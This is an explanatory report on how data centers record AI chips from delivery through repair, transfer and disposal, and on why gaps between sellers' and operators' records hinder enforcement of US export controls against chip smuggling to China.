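# Inventory, transfer and disposal records for AI chips in large data centers

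## Why would anyone need a record for each AI chip?

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI systems. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. A large data center holds tens of thousands of accelerators, each with a serial number that the maker uses to identify that one unit. Sellers and carriers produce shipment records, such as invoices, packing lists, export filings and customs entries. The company that operates the chip keeps an asset record, which lists the chip's identity, location, owner and history.

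Companies would keep most of these records anyway, for warranty claims and accounting. Governments take an interest because the United States restricts who may have the most powerful chips, mainly to keep them from AI developers in China, and many have reached China anyway. In the most detailed public estimate of how many, the high end is more than five times the low end. The number is uncertain partly because nobody routinely checks the seller's list of chips against the list of chips the buyer still has.

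### One unit may be 1 chip, 8 or 72

AI chips travel as parts of larger equipment. The factory packages the silicon with its memory and mounts the package on a small board called a module. In a common type of server, eight modules sit on a larger baseboard inside the server's case. The servers go into a rack, a steel cabinet somewhat taller than a person. Nvidia also sells whole racks as single products. Its GB300 NVL72 holds 72 GPUs, in 18 trays of four, along with 36 general-purpose processors. Fortune reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the weight of such a system at nearly two tons. Some accelerators instead come as cards that fit an ordinary server, often with one chip per card.

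An invoice that counts "units" may not show how many chips were sold. An order for ten units is 10 chips if the units are single-chip cards, 80 if they are eight-chip servers and 720 if they are NVL72 racks. Records that count different things can also make chips seem to be missing. If a packing list gives 80 modules and the data center's database has one line for each of the ten eight-chip servers that hold them, a clerk who compared the totals would report 70 items missing, even though every chip was in place.

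Customs paperwork is no more detailed. Nvidia classifies its cards under customs code 8473.30, for computer parts, and apparently classifies its complete systems under 8471.50, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. The site adds that the codes alone are not enough to distinguish an AI server from a cheap laptop.

Even an exact count of chips doesn't show how powerful they are, so researchers often convert the count to "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia GPU from 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this means dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's. The two measures can differ widely. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the servers at issue in one American prosecution, involving staff of the server maker Supermicro, held about 80,000 chips, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The second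 figure is higher because Epoch AI assumes that many of the chips were the newer and faster B200.

### The hands a chip passes through

Nvidia designs its chips and pays contract manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. A server maker such as Supermicro or Dell builds them into machines. A distributor may buy the machines and resell them, and freight companies and warehouses handle them in between. The machines end up with a data center owner, who has the building, power and cooling. The last party is the tenant, who rents either floor space for its own servers or time on somebody else's.

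Megaspeed, a cloud company registered in Singapore, leased space in data centers and rented out the machines it kept there. Press reports cited by Epoch AI suggest that it bought from Nvidia directly and from the server maker Aivres. The analyst Erich Grunewald writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that it installed the machines in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Nvidia's invoices record the sales to Megaspeed, the operator of each building can see whether the racks are on its floor, and Megaspeed knows who is renting them. Each party can do its own job without knowing what the others know.

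### What US law controls

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exports of commercial goods that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Diversion means moving a controlled item to a place, user or use that the rules have not authorized. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said Washington wanted servers to go where they were supposed to go and not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025).

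The EAR cover three kinds of movement, and *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives a recent case for most of them.

- An export sends an item out of the United States. In a smuggling case that prosecutors unsealed in December 2025, people at American warehouses allegedly put a fictitious brand on AI chips and described them as "adapters" before shipping them.
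- A reexport sends an item from one foreign country to another. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) has an example. The servers had come from one Asian country and were on their way to a second, under a declaration that called them electric components.
- An in-country transfer changes the end use or the end user inside one foreign country. In January 2026 a European company paid $1.5 million to settle a case in which its Chinese subsidiary had passed chipmaking items to a factory on the Entity List, the US list of restricted foreign parties.

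The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover many products made abroad with US technology, so they can apply to a server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia that never enters the United States.

The two most important classifications are 3A090, which covers the chip itself, and 4A090, which covers computers and assemblies that contain it. Paragraphs ending in ".z" cover products classified under other headings, such as encryption equipment, that contain a controlled chip. BIS confirmed this in June 2026 in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026). A chip therefore remains controlled whether it is loose or one of 72 in a rack.

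BIS classifies a chip mostly by its total processing performance, which is roughly the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A score of 4,800 or more puts a chip in 3A090.a, the strictest paragraph. Some slower chips also qualify if their performance is high enough for their area. The H100 performs a little under 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores nearly 16,000.

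Whether a controlled chip needs a license depends on where it is going, who will have it and how they will use it. On November 19, 2026, a new BIS rule restored license requirements for the groups of countries that the EAR treat as security concerns, including China, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers in the five added countries are exempt if they or their ultimate parents have US headquarters and the seller reports the transaction. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China case by case, under conditions set out in the Federal Register.

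The November rule also requires a license for chips that the seller knows will go to a data center providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s. Later changes of use count too, so a server that stays in the same rack in Johor can start to need a license because its owner has found a different customer. Shipment records would not show that change.

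### Two lists that nobody compares

A seller knows which chips it shipped and to whom, and an operator should know which chips it holds. The EAR require parties to keep records of their transactions, but no routine procedure compares the two lists. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) proposes that BIS require a notification for every export, reexport and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip. That would give the government its own running list.

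The best-known attempt at a comparison concerned Megaspeed, which reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000. Grunewald reports that two of the eight data center operators Nvidia told officials it had visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Without the serial numbers, an outsider cannot tell whether the first count missed chips in storage or whether the two totals cover the same units.

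National trade records can disagree in the same way. Isabel Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because trading partners' figures often differ for ordinary reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, and customs totals in dollars cannot identify individual chips. Still, a gap that large in one category is hard to explain by ordinary differences in record-keeping.

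### How many chips have gone astray

Most estimates concern smuggling into China, the outcome that worries US officials most. They leave out computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its researchers repeatedly simulated two smuggling routes under different assumptions. In one, shell companies buy modest quantities from resellers and send them on. In the other, a real cloud company acts as a front, buys in bulk from server makers and reexports some of the chips. As a rough check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock on offer averaged about 1,200 chips in the server listings and 400 in the card listings, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. They called the marketplace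 data patchy and probably unreliable.

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a median estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 466,000 physical chips, with an interval of 211,000 to 1.09 million. Epoch AI used two methods. In the first, it added up the publicly alleged cases, which total about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to account for allegations that may be false or overstated and raised it to account for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. In the second, it multiplied the likely number of Chinese gray-market vendors by the likely sales of each and added an allowance for chips that never pass through a vendor, which gave a median of about 700,000.

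Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating total smuggling from the cases that are detected. If 100,000 smuggled chips have been detected, the true total is 125,000 if investigators catch 80% of the traffic, 400,000 if they catch 25%, and a million if they catch 10%. Epoch AI estimates a detection rate of about 25%, with a lower limit of 10% and an upper limit given as 60% in one part of its report and 80% in another. It based the estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is reasonable without better data, but those rates may not apply to chip smuggling.

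Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for nearly nine-tenths of the listed chips, measured in H100-equivalents. The Megaspeed entry consists of the 50,000 chips that Nvidia failed to find in its first audit. Epoch AI is unsure how many of them reached China, so its estimate allows for any number from zero to 50,000. A completed inventory with serial numbers would narrow that range more than further modeling would.

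The three estimates roughly agree, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate because they are largely not independent. Epoch AI took its vendor counts for 2024 and most of its sales figures from CNAS. A ChinaTalk projection for 2025 also started from the CNAS number; added to the CNAS figure for 2024, it gives 452,000 H100-equivalents.

The documented figure is far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 diverted shipments of Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought. C4ADS thinks these counts almost certainly understate the traffic.

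Nvidia's account has changed over the same period. In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed to the weight of the machines, an argument that works for a two-ton rack but less well for a card or a single server. On December 3, 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "no company alone can stop smuggling", in his prepared *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* also quotes the company calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket". Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing is about 3% of the world's stock of AI computing, but roughly a third of China's.

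## What does a data center write down when chips arrive and go into service?

A seller's list of shipped chips can reveal missing chips only if the buyer has a list to compare it with. The buyer compiles most of that list between placing an order and switching the machines on. Suppose an operator orders 50 servers with eight GPUs each for a new data hall.

### From the purchase order to the rack

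The purchase order lists the seller, model, quantity and price. It usually has no serial numbers, because the seller has not yet set aside particular machines. The buyer can first get the serial numbers from the advance shipping notice, a message the seller sends when the goods leave, which lists the shipment's contents and the carrier's tracking numbers. If the notice includes serial numbers, staff at the loading dock can check that the right servers arrived. Otherwise they can only check the quantity.

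Some universities publish their procedures for the next steps. Under Dartmouth's *Secure Delivery and Inventory Management of Servers*, the employee who will escort a delivery opens a log as soon as the shipping details arrive and enters the vendor, tracking number, expected date and description. When the equipment arrives, staff record the time and who delivered it, compare it with the purchase order and check for signs of tampering. They also log who took it to the data center, who unpacked it and when. They then record the serial number, again with names and times. If a machine goes missing, the log helps narrow down when it disappeared and who was handling it.

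Staff who follow UT Austin's *Shipment and Receiving* also record the owner, the cost, the account to charge, the technician responsible and whether the item matches the order. They then decide whether it needs an asset tag, a label with the university's inventory number.

A company that receives thousands of GPUs at a time has more reason to automate this work. Sunbird's *Asset Lifecycle Management*, a guide to the company's data center software, describes staff scanning each box and entering a storage location, so that the server is in the database before it leaves the loading dock. Because the serial number comes from the outside of the box, the entry would be wrong if the factory mislabeled the box or somebody swapped its contents on the way. An operator that follows Supermicro's *Preparing Your Data Center for a Smooth Hardware Installation* would catch this in a staging area, where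 engineers look for shipping damage, confirm the serial numbers and update the firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware.

Technicians then mount the server in a rack. Sunbird has them scan the box again, which opens the existing record instead of creating a second one, and enter the cabinet and the server's height in it. The entry might read "hall 2, row F, cabinet 14, units 21 to 28", where a unit is 1.75 inches of rack height. They also change the status to "Installed" and put barcode tags on the front and back of the server for later counts.

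When an eight-GPU server is first powered on, software can read the serial number of every GPU without anyone opening the case. An operator that saves these numbers has a list of chips taken from the machines rather than from the seller's paperwork.

In a shared building, the landlord may have none of these records. The University of Arkansas' *Administering Equipment in the Data Center* makes equipment owners responsible for managing their equipment throughout its life. The university asks them for the purchase order number and the equipment's cooling, power and network needs. If a commercial landlord worked the same way in a building like the ones where Megaspeed leased space, it would know how much electricity a cabinet draws but not which GPUs are in it.

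### What a usable record contains

To be of use in tracing chips, a record needs the fields below. Operators have ordinary business reasons to keep most of them.

| Field | Do operators normally keep it? |
|---|---|
| Serial numbers of the rack, the server and each GPU | Rack and server, yes; GPUs less reliably |
| Part number and model | Yes, for repairs and spare parts |
| Operator's own asset tag | Yes, for physical counts |
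| Seller, purchase order and invoice | Yes, for payment and warranty claims |
| Dates of receipt and first use | Yes, for accounting |
| Site, room, cabinet and position | Yes, so that technicians can find the machine |
| Legal owner | Yes, for accounts, taxes and loans |
| Person responsible | Yes |
| Tenant | Yes, but often in billing records and not in the server's entry |
| Headquarters of the tenant and of its ultimate parent | Only for export control |
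| Export classification, such as 3A090 or 4A090 | Only for export control |
| License number, exception, or reason why no license was needed | Only for export control |

The records also need to link the serial numbers, so that each GPU is tied to a server and each server to a rack. Sims Lifecycle, a company that disposes of data center equipment, asks its customers for similar links, which it calls "parent/child designations", when they list racks, servers and hard drives. Scanning the tag on an eight-GPU server then accounts for all eight GPUs. An operator with 50 of these servers and no links would have 50 server numbers and 400 GPU numbers and could not tell which belong together.

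The export-control fields matter long after delivery. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) advises data centers outside the United States that the controls can apply to a chip's import, use, storage, transfer within a country and disposal. It also lists warning signs that BIS wants companies to look for, including an unknown installation address, a customer that will not disclose where its parent company is headquartered, and a cloud company that cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

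Sellers are supposed to ask about these things before a sale, but an operator has no commercial reason to attach the answers to each server. The exporter usually applies for the license, so the operator has the license number only if the seller passes it on. The tenant is even harder to record. An operator that leases a whole hall to one customer can fill in the field once, but a cloud company may assign a machine to different customers from one day to the next. Since November 2026 a change of customer can create a license requirement for some data centers, so a record that names only the first tenant soon becomes unreliable. The headquarters field also depends on what the customer says about itself, and Morgan Lewis warns companies not to rely on signed statements when other facts suggest a violation.

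### Reading serial numbers from running machines

Nvidia's nvidia-smi tool lists the GPUs in a machine. It reports each GPU's serial number, which Nvidia says matches the one printed on the board, and its UUID, a unique identifier that isn't printed on any label. So normally only the serial number can tie a running GPU to an invoice or packing list. According to Dell's *How to identify a failed NVIDIA GPU (Slot) with Nvidia-SMI*, a technician can use either number to find the right slot, but the serial number is easier to search for.

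Nvidia warns that GPUs on the same board may share a serial number, so a script that counts distinct serial numbers could undercount the chips. An operator should therefore save the UUID as well. The tool can also report part numbers. On systems made up of trays, it can report the chassis serial number and the slot and tray that hold the GPU, so the operator can link each GPU to its tray and chassis.

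The tool works only where the operating system and Nvidia's driver are running, and an operator that rents out whole machines may have given the tenant control of both. The usual workaround is the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer inside the server that can work while the main system is off. Nvidia (2023) explains how to find GPU serial numbers through the controllers in Dell, HPE and Lenovo servers, but notes that some servers have no such controller and that some controllers cannot list GPU serial numbers.

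Redfish is a common standard for querying these controllers over a network, so a single program can collect the parts lists of all 50 servers. The standard, which the industry body DMTF maintains, has fields for a processor's serial number, part number, UUID and location, and a link to the certificates a device can use to prove its identity. A server can also report an empty slot by marking the processor "Absent". However, DMTF lets manufacturers leave the serial number and part number blank, so an operator that needs GPU serial numbers has to test that a server reports them before buying. OpenBMC, an open-source project that makes controller software, has a field for an asset tag next to the chassis serial number, so the record can hold both the operator's own number and the manufacturer's.

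Even a full set of data from the hardware can need cleaning up. In Nvidia's sample Redfish output, a baseboard and a GPU have the same 13-digit serial number, and the chassis number is blank. These are probably placeholder values, but an operator that found the same pattern in real data would need other fields to tell the board from the chip.

The operator can then compare the collected list with the asset database. Suppose the database has 400 GPUs and the software finds 391. The totals differ by nine, but a comparison of serial numbers might turn up 11 things to explain:

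- Ten GPUs in the database did not answer. Eight are in a server that is off for maintenance, one has failed, and a technician has taken one out.
- One GPU answered but is not in the database. The technician installed it as a replacement and did not update the record.

Nothing in this example is missing, and the operator would still need somebody to look at two or three servers to be sure.

Software can find only machines that have power and a network connection, so it misses spare GPUs in a storeroom and servers still in their boxes. Whoever controls a server's software may also be able to falsify the data it sends. Attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a secret key, is meant to make that harder. Nvidia already collects IP addresses and identifying certificates from the GPUs of customers who use its confidential computing service (Nvidia, 2025).

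### Counting by hand

In a physical count, staff walk the aisles and scan the tags, and the software lists the differences from the database. Staff find missing servers by looking for each one listed in the database, and they find unrecorded servers by checking the database for each one on the floor. Someone worried about diversion needs the first kind of count at the site that bought the chips and the second kind at a site that may have received them.

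Tags are on the outside of the server, so scanning one confirms that the case is present, but not the eight GPUs inside it. Nvidia prints a GPU card's serial number on the card, near the bracket that holds it in the server. Reading it generally means shutting down and opening the server, which is impractical for tens of thousands of chips. An operator can instead scan the cases by hand, read the GPU serial numbers with software, and open a small sample of servers to check that the records match.

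How often a data center counts its equipment depends mostly on the operator's own policy. Some companies count a whole site once a year, and others count a few rows at a time all year round. US federal grant rules require a university that buys equipment with grant money to count it and reconcile the result with its records at least once every two years. A smuggler could move AI chips within days of delivery, possibly long before the next count.

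An inventory's accuracy rate means little until its owner defines an error. Listing a server in cabinet 14 when it is in cabinet 15 is an error that matters to the technician who has to find it, but not to an export official. If 1% of the entries in a 50,000-chip facility were wrong, staff would have to account for 500 chips, enough to fill more than 60 eight-GPU servers. A diverted shipment of that size would be hard to tell from ordinary mistakes until staff had resolved most of them.

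### Lists for accountants, insurers and lenders

Operators also have to list their machines for accountants, who have no interest in export control. Accountants spread the cost of a server over its useful life, so they need its price and the date it went into service. In CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), for example, the American cloud company and its lenders assume that GPU equipment lasts six years, so a $360,000 server would lose $5,000 of its value each month. Depreciation covers the full first month if the server goes into service by the 15th, and starts the next month if it goes into service later. These calculations don't require serial numbers, so 50 identical servers could appear in the books as a single $18 million line.

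A data center may also have to list its equipment for property tax. In Haskell County, Texas, a tax agreement for a data center counts servers and racks among the project's business property. Warranty claims are more useful for tracing individual units, because manufacturers generally check a serial number before they honor one. The manufacturer then learns which units came back for repair and who sent them, although a buyer with smuggled chips has good reason not to file a claim.

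Lenders have the strongest motive to know where the machines are, since they may have to seize them. In May 2026, CoreWeave signed an agreement that lets a subsidiary borrow up to $3.1 billion, mainly to buy GPU servers and related equipment. Before the lenders pay out for servers, title must generally have passed to CoreWeave's side, or be about to, and the servers must have arrived at or near the data center. The hall must also have power, and insurance must be in force. For every borrowing after the first, CoreWeave must also hand over the purchase orders.

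CoreWeave must give the lenders the serial numbers of the racks within 60 days of each borrowing. For individual GPUs, it only has to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to pass on a copy of any document listing them that it receives from either of two parties, whose names it redacted. If the racks are NVL72s, each serial number covers 72 GPUs, and a lender could find every rack in place without knowing whether all the trays were still inside. The lenders can probably accept this because they have a claim on substantially everything the subsidiary owns, so they don't have to name each chip to secure it.

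CoreWeave also sends a monthly construction and installation report, and the lenders' agent may send people to inspect the property. CoreWeave pays for only one visit a year unless it defaults. This comes closer to routine outside checking than what most operators have. But the lenders are guarding against large losses, and CoreWeave must promptly notify them of any theft, fire or other loss above $80 million. That is about 2,400 GPUs at roughly $34,000 each, the average implied by Megaspeed's reported imports. The clause would not require CoreWeave to report a smaller theft, though one could still show up in the monthly reports or during a visit.

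The agreement also requires insurance certificates for each borrowing. CoreWeave's public filing omits the detailed insurance schedule, so it doesn't show whether insurers receive serial numbers.

CoreWeave now regularly borrows this way and announced another such loan, for $2.6 billion, in August 2026. Under that loan, it may lease the machines to new customers when the first contracts end, so the tenant could change while every serial number and rack position stayed the same. Lenders also have a reason to care about export status, because US rules forbid anyone to finance a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A loan filing in Shanghai has also figured in a diversion case, but an operator that pays cash creates no such record.

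Even lists kept honestly can disagree about who owns a machine that has never moved. CoreWeave can buy servers and resell them to the borrowing subsidiary with its own invoice. The subsidiary then has about two months to get the original seller's warranties transferred to it. Under some tax arrangements, another party holds legal title. Someone comparing the original seller's invoice with the lenders' file could find two or three owners for the same rack, and would need an asset record that lists the earlier owners as well as the latest.

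## What happens to the record when a chip is repaired, moved, sold or scrapped?

The list an operator compiles at delivery goes out of date as soon as a technician replaces a part. Moves, sales and disposals also make it inaccurate, but less often. In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, staff probably replace several GPUs a day, and each replacement adds to the differences between the seller's invoice and what is in the racks.

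### Repair changes the chips and keeps the server

*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs its AI machines. Monitoring software takes a machine offline when it detects a possible fault, and a set of tests then runs for many hours. If the machine fails them, a diagnostic program identifies which of its more than 100 replaceable parts is probably at fault. A technician either unplugs and reconnects that part or replaces it, and the machine is tested again. This repeats until the machine passes or an expert takes over. The program is right more than 95% of the time when it identifies a part as faulty, so a few of the parts it flags are sound. A sound GPU that is returned to stock may end up in a different server without ever having failed.

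Operators rarely wait for a failed GPU to come back. In a repair return, the operator sends the failed unit to the maker or seller, which usually supplies a different unit of the same model. In an advance replacement, the seller ships the new unit before the operator returns the failed one. Large operators also keep spares on site, so a technician can fix the server at once and the seller's unit can replace the spare later.

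Suppose GPU A fails in a server. The technician installs GPU B from the spare pool and sends A back to the maker, and three weeks later the maker sends GPU C, which goes into the spare pool. The server keeps its serial number, asset tag, cabinet position and line in the accounts, and the original invoice still lists A. The maker may repair A and send it to another customer as a replacement, so A could legitimately turn up in another country without a sale between the two operators.

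Anyone tracing A needs both the operator's repair ticket, which can show that B replaced A, and the maker's return file, which can show that the maker sent out C in exchange for A.

Repair tickets often don't identify the replacement chip. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes the tickets for a cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Each ticket lists the affected GPU, the type of fault, when it occurred and sometimes when staff closed the ticket, but not the replacement. This is enough to study failures. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of the Delta supercomputer in Illinois, identifies each GPU by its server and its address on the server's internal connection. That address belongs to the slot, so it stays the same when staff replace a GPU, as they do at Delta when one repeatedly fails to work around bad memory. A study that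 tracks slots would therefore attribute the old GPU's history to the new one.

A fuller record is possible. *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025) uses public data about Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019. The data include GPU serial numbers, locations, failures and life spans, taken from inventory runs and failure logs. Titan had 18,688 GPUs (*GATE*, 2025), but the data cover more than 30,000 (*SSH-Net*, 2026). Most of the extra GPUs were presumably replacements. If so, an inspector who arrived in 2019 with the original packing lists would have found thousands of GPUs that were not on them.

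### How many serial numbers change in a year

No operator in these studies gives a yearly replacement rate for a modern fleet of 100,000 chips, so any estimate has to rely on related figures. The most detailed come from Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a training job that used about 32,000 GPUs. Of the 678 interruptions it classifies, 214 came from the GPU itself, mostly from its memory.

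At eight GPUs per server, 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers. At Meta's rate, those servers would have about 29 interruptions a day, or 10,500 a year, and GPUs would cause about 3,300 of the yearly total.

Salpekar and colleagues also say that larger jobs fail more often, with a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. That is 29,200 failures a year, of which GPUs would cause about 9,200 if their share stayed the same. Meta's earlier Llama 3 training run had a similar rate of GPU failures. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, which would be roughly 9,000 a year on 100,000 GPUs.

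| Source | What it counts | Per 100,000 GPUs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 training run, 2024 | Interruptions caused by GPUs | About 9,000 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, job on 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions caused by GPUs | About 3,300 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, at 100,000 GPUs | Same, if the GPU share is unchanged | About 9,200 |
| *DumpsterCluster* (2026) | GPUs actually replaced | About 800 |

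Interruption counts can differ from replacement counts. A restart or a reconnected part fixes some faults, and one bad machine can cause several interruptions. Meta, for example, traced 37 interruptions to seven servers. Conversely, GPUs that fail during testing need replacing without ever interrupting a job. The last row of the table counts replacements, but it covers only a year's log of 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s, in which 58 incidents led to the replacement of one GPU. In a fleet that small, one replacement is also compatible with a true rate of a little over 4% a year.

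Warranty costs are less useful for estimating failure rates. Warranty Week (2026) calculates that Nvidia's claims rose from 0.17% of product sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.90% in the fourth. This rate is a share of revenue and covers all of Nvidia's products. It also divides claims on chips sold in earlier years by current sales, which have grown very quickly, so it probably understates how often the older chips fail.

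Meta tracks the hardware-swap rate needed for this calculation. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists it among the measures Meta uses for both its Nvidia and AMD fleets. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) gives it as a ratio between two Meta research clusters, one of which swapped GPUs about three times as often as the other, perhaps because its jobs used them more heavily.

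A fair working range is therefore 1,000 to 9,000 replacements a year. The middle figure is 3,300, or about nine a day. Each replacement removes one serial number from the active list and adds another, so at the middle figure staff would have to make about 6,600 changes a year. After three years at that rate, nearly one in ten GPUs would not match the original invoice.

More serial numbers change if technicians replace more than the failed chip. The same Meta researchers expected Nvidia's 72-GPU racks to change the unit of repair from a server to a rack. If technicians swap a whole four-GPU tray for each fault, 3,300 faults change 13,200 GPU serial numbers. If they swap an eight-GPU baseboard each time, 26,400 change.

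These failure rates vary too much to expose theft. Suppose an operator sells 500 working chips to a smuggler and writes them off as failures. Its reported failures would rise from 3,300 to 3,800 a year, a much smaller difference than the one between Meta's two clusters. The rate would look normal, but the manufacturer would have no return records for those 500 chips.

### Chips in transit and on the shelf

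At any moment, some of the chips in an operator's records are away for repair. In *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025), Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues at Nvidia and Carnegie Mellon University assume that replacing failed hardware takes three to five days, but add that this may be too low for hardware in high demand. Other evidence also suggests longer waits. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a training cluster of about 2,000 accelerators where repair time depended mainly on the schedule of the outside company that serviced them. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites monthly hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% at IBM, with many of the failures needing the vendor's help.

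With 3,300 returns a year, about 45 chips are in transit at any time if turnaround takes five days, and about 500 if it takes eight weeks. An operator could therefore truthfully say that 500 missing chips are away for repair, and an inspector could check this only against the maker's receipts and the carrier's tracking.

Spares are a larger stock. According to *AIReSim* (2026), operators need spare servers to replace failed ones sent away for testing. They need more when software ties many GPUs together, because one failure can idle the whole group. Arfeen and colleagues calculate that a job on 32,000 GPUs arranged in groups of 64 would need about 2,500 spare GPUs to keep running at full size, and they designed their method to avoid that expense. An operator that buys that many spares owns thousands of controlled chips that are idle most of the time, and a few hundred could be removed without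 any visible effect on the workload.

### What US rules require of the failed part

A replacement GPU sent abroad is an export, but the seller often doesn't need to apply for a new license. A license exception for repairs, known as RPL (section 740.10 of the EAR), gives standing permission for shipments that meet certain conditions. According to the December 2025 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions*, RPL is one of the few exceptions still open for controlled AI chips going to restricted destinations. RPL also covers transfers within one foreign country, for example from a seller's local depot.

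The eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, sets these conditions for replacement parts:

- The supplier may send only one part for each part that it replaces, and only for immediate repair.
- The new part may not improve the equipment, so a supplier could not use RPL to replace a failed H100 with an H200.
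- The equipment must have reached its owner lawfully, and nobody may have violated the terms of the original authorization.
- Only the original exporter may send the part, or a company that has confirmed that the original shipment had proper authority.
- Somebody must either destroy the failed part abroad or return it promptly to the supplier or to a foreign company that the supplier controls.

The supplier also may not send parts abroad to be stocked for future use, except to replenish spares that the government authorized along with the original equipment. An operator in Malaysia that wants 2,000 spare GPUs therefore has to get them authorized when it buys the machines, or separately later.

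Separate conditions apply when a supplier replaces a whole defective machine. The supplier may charge only for transport and labor, and may not use the exception for equipment that has worn out. For many countries of security concern, it must also replace the machine within the warranty period or 12 months of delivery, whichever is shorter. A single GPU module probably counts as a part, because the rule's example of a subassembly is a circuit board with components mounted on it. An NVL72 rack is a machine, but an eight-GPU baseboard is harder to classify because the rule excludes "major subsystems" from its definition of parts.

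The weak point is proof that the old chip was destroyed or returned. The exporter must keep a certification of this for explosives detectors, scanners that find concealed objects, and a set of military items called the "600 series", but not for AI chips. The general duty to keep records for five years still applies, but section 740.10 does not name a document that would prove a GPU's destruction or say how many days "promptly" allows.

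Returning a GPU to the supplier creates a waybill and a receiving scan, which are held by two companies unconnected with the operator. The other permitted option is to destroy the GPU on site, which may leave no evidence except the operator's word.

### Repairs that leave no record with the maker

Smuggled chips cannot be lawfully repaired under the RPL conditions. In China, independent workshops repair them, according to *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a July 2025 Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. Two companies in Shenzhen, which mostly repaired H100s, said that about a dozen small companies offered the service. One said it repaired up to 500 AI chips a month, and the other up to 200. The larger company tested repaired chips in a room that could hold 256 servers, under conditions like those of a customer's data center.

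Repairing a GPU costs much less than buying one. One firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, and the other charged about a tenth of the original price. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could then sell legally in China, cost more than 125,000 yuan per chip when bought in an eight-GPU server. A GPU that an American operator writes off as broken can therefore be worth smuggling.

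The workshops' figures allow a rough check on how many banned chips China has. Together the two companies could repair 8,400 chips a year. If 3.3% to 9.2% of GPUs need repair each year, as in the calculation above, that is enough for roughly 90,000 to 250,000 chips. This range includes the CNAS median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, but it is weak evidence because the companies quoted maximum capacity, the total leaves out their competitors, and some of the chips are A100s, which China could buy legally until September 2022.

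Nvidia's record of the chip may therefore end with a sale to a distributor in another country, while the workshop in Shenzhen knows the serial number and the current owner. Repair can also make the chip harder to identify. The workshops replace broken parts, and since Nvidia cannot legally supply them, some probably come from other boards. If a repairer moved a processor to a working board, the serial number would probably stay with the old board.

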